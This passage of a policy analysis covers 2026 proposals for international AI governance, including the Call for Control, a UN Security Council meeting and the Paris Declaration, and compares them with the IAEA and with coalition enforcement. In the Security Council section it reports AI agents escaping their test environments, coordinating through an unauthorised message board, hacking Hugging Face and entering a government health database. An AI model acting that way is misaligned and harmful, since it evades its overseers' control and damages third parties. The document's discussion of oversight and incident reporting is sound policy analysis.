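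2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

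The first of the institution's functions closely matches the IAEA's work. The IAEA publishes nuclear safety standards, which most countries apply by choice.

The second is vaguer. The IAEA verifies states' declarations itself, under agreements that oblige them to admit its inspectors. An institution that "enables" verification might do the same, or it might only develop test methods and train staff for national institutes. The weaker version would be much easier to set up, but each government would still decide whether outsiders could examine its companies' models.

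Under the Call, the institution could convene states because of what a model can do, even if its developer had broken no rule. This power suits AI because the technology's dangers may appear before any law covers them. The IAEA has no close equivalent, since its Board responds to actual or possible breaches of an agreement.

To convene states in time, the institution would have to know that a model had crossed the threshold. If the threshold were the ability to break into a hospital's network without human help, the developer would probably find out first, in its own tests before release. The institution would learn of the results in time only if the developer had to report them or outside evaluators already worked inside the company.

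The leaders' one-page appeal asks governments only to explore the idea, so it understandably does not mention declarations, a right of entry or penalties. But the IAEA's safeguards depend on declarations and a right of entry, and governments would have to negotiate both from the beginning.

As of 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed the statement, along with von der Leyen for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Another country may have joined, since the statement remained open to new signatories. France was not on the Finnish list, and Stanciuc also names it among the missing powers, along with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India.

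Only eight of the 27 EU governments were on the Finnish list. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were the largest, and Italy and Poland were absent. But Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed, which makes it harder to dismiss the institution as a European attempt to control American companies.

### The Security Council hears from the developers

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to call a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked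 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

The four invited speakers were Sam Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

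Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, Altman and Amodei gave the Council different priorities. Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei came closest to proposing an inspectorate, since he wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

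Delangue was more worried about only a few companies or countries having powerful AI. He wanted more open-source AI and suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do. These records would help other companies defend themselves. An inspectorate could use them too, because a full record is harder to falsify convincingly than a summary.

All four asked for better reporting of AI incidents, and the IAEA offers a useful precedent. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify the agency or the affected countries of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. Negotiators could move fast because the convention required only reporting and gave nobody a right to inspect reactors.

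An AI convention of this kind would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves traces only on those computers, where the company may overlook them. Governments would therefore depend on developers and victims to report incidents, and would need to protect employees who reveal what a company has hidden.

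### The American, Chinese and British positions

The US government opposes a global regulator. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that in November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that he opposed robust regulation.

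China publicly takes the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and safety, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the Chinese position as support for shared global governance. In July 2025, China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai.

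The Chinese government risks little by supporting global governance while the United States blocks it, and China might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Joining a Chinese-led organisation could give European governments a channel to Chinese developers, but it would anger the United States, which supplies most of their chips and frontier models.

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should proceed by consensus. Russia and the United States both have a veto, so if an AI institution reported violations to the Council, as the IAEA does, either country could block any binding response.

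The United States rejects global governance but accepts some limited agreements. The Center on International Cooperation describes a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own work, so Washington is evidently willing to exchange warnings with its main rival. Incident reporting is therefore the most likely starting point for an agreement that includes both countries, though they could continue to handle it between themselves and leave Europe out.

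Britain hopes to bring the two sides together when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement that year. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But it works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules. The US government could agree to technical standards for testing and still refuse to let anyone check how American companies apply them. Even without those checks, the standards would help European regulators, who have no agreed way of deciding when a developer has done enough to prevent a disaster.

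France, which convened the Council meeting, wants Europe to compete in AI as well as regulate it. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards. The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the models it uses. Von der Leyen was more willing to leave frontier AI development to others. She and Macron did more than any other European leaders to put AI safety on the agenda that month, but they disagreed about Europe's role in developing AI.

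### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies made three commitments in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which they signed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands published the declaration the next day.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which could include test methods and results. This could help Europe set up an independent AI agency. EU case law allows such agencies to make technical judgements more readily than political ones, and a common test method would make more of their decisions technical.

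In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to make sure they can shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, which covers models that a company never sells in Europe. The wording on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies.

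Under the third commitment, the signatories will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and in considering its possible scope. This is the only mention of a possible new body, and it appears in a passage about incident reports, so the mechanism, if governments built it, would probably resemble a warning network more than an inspectorate.

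| | IAEA | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Publishes nuclear safety standards | A new institution would set them | Signatories will develop a common framework |
| Verification | Sends its own inspectors | The institution would "enable" it | Independent evaluators, where appropriate |
| Response to danger | Reports breaches to the Security Council | The institution would convene states | Signatories will share warnings |
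| Permanent body | Since 1957 | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories may explore a "cooperation mechanism" |

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Within seven weeks they went from asking the UN to explore an institution to asking whether a mechanism would be useful. They may have accepted the weaker wording to win over Japan, Britain and the companies. In return they got written promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whereas no company signed the Call.

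| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only (list of 21 September) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
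| Neither | United States, China, India and most other countries |

The Paris signatories name the Call among the efforts that prepared the way for their own, so the division is less hostile than the table may suggest. The Commission's absence from the Paris group is still a serious gap, because the Commission supervises frontier models in the EU and the group will write the common framework.

Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The other signatories were Hugging Face and five smaller developers: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia. Governments can therefore expect early warnings from some of the leading laboratories, but a company that did not sign could overtake them without having promised any warning.

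### Advice from the Commission's scientists and ethicists

A week after the Paris meeting, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional guardrails are no longer enough and that the EU should not compromise its existing laws under outside pressure. The advice came four months after the EU postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems.

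The two groups want the pace of AI to depend on the risk. Low-risk applications could advance faster, while systems that act with great autonomy or would be difficult to withdraw would first need stronger testing and human oversight. This proposal is more precise than von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier, and the EU could apply it to products on its own market. It is less useful against dangers that arise before deployment, when a European regulator has no release to delay. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing.

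The advisers also want Europe to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign governments that develop it, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents. Whatever happens at the UN, European governments could hire evaluators and buy test equipment without waiting for a treaty, and an international institution would need both.

### What a coalition could do without Washington and Beijing

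The 24 countries that signed at least one of the two texts produce about a quarter of the world's economic output. They have promised to cooperate, but neither text is a treaty, and most of the countries would need new national laws to enforce common rules. The EU already has such a law, and it applies in all 27 member states whether or not their leaders signed either text.

A coalition could test any model that companies sell in its markets, because its evaluators could use the model as customers do. It could also inspect data centres on its members' territory. Members could divide the tests among their national institutes and accept one another's results, so a developer would face one thorough evaluation instead of two dozen and would have a reason to cooperate.

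The coalition could enforce its rules by barring a company from selling a model in its members' markets. For example, a developer that earns 100 a year, 25 of it from coalition countries, would do better to obey a rule as long as obeying costs less than 25. If tests delayed its releases and cost it 5 in lost sales, it would comply. If the coalition demanded a year's pause in training while rivals carried on, the developer might lose half its customers worldwide, which would cost it 50, so it would leave the coalition's markets instead. The coalition could therefore probably require testing, but it could hardly dictate the pace of development.

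If a country that accounted for 10 of the 25 withdrew from the ban, the others could make the developer give up at most 15. Countries would be most tempted to withdraw when a banned model was much better than the alternatives, which is also when the ban would matter most. The United States might also retaliate against a ban with tariffs. A large coalition could withstand these more easily than the EU alone, provided its members agreed in advance to respond together.

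The coalition has less influence over chips. Of the five governments that matter most to Haydn Belfield's proposed chip agreement, only the Dutch and Japanese have signed either text. They could restrict exports of chipmaking machines and materials, but could not trace finished chips worldwide without help from the American and Taiwanese companies that design and make them.

The coalition could evaluate models still in development only if companies invited its evaluators in. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, and the Paris signatories have promised some support for independent evaluation. A contract could set out what the evaluators may see and when they must raise an alarm, but the US government could overrule it. Another order like the one it gave Anthropic in June, which barred foreign nationals, would shut out most of an international institution's evaluators.
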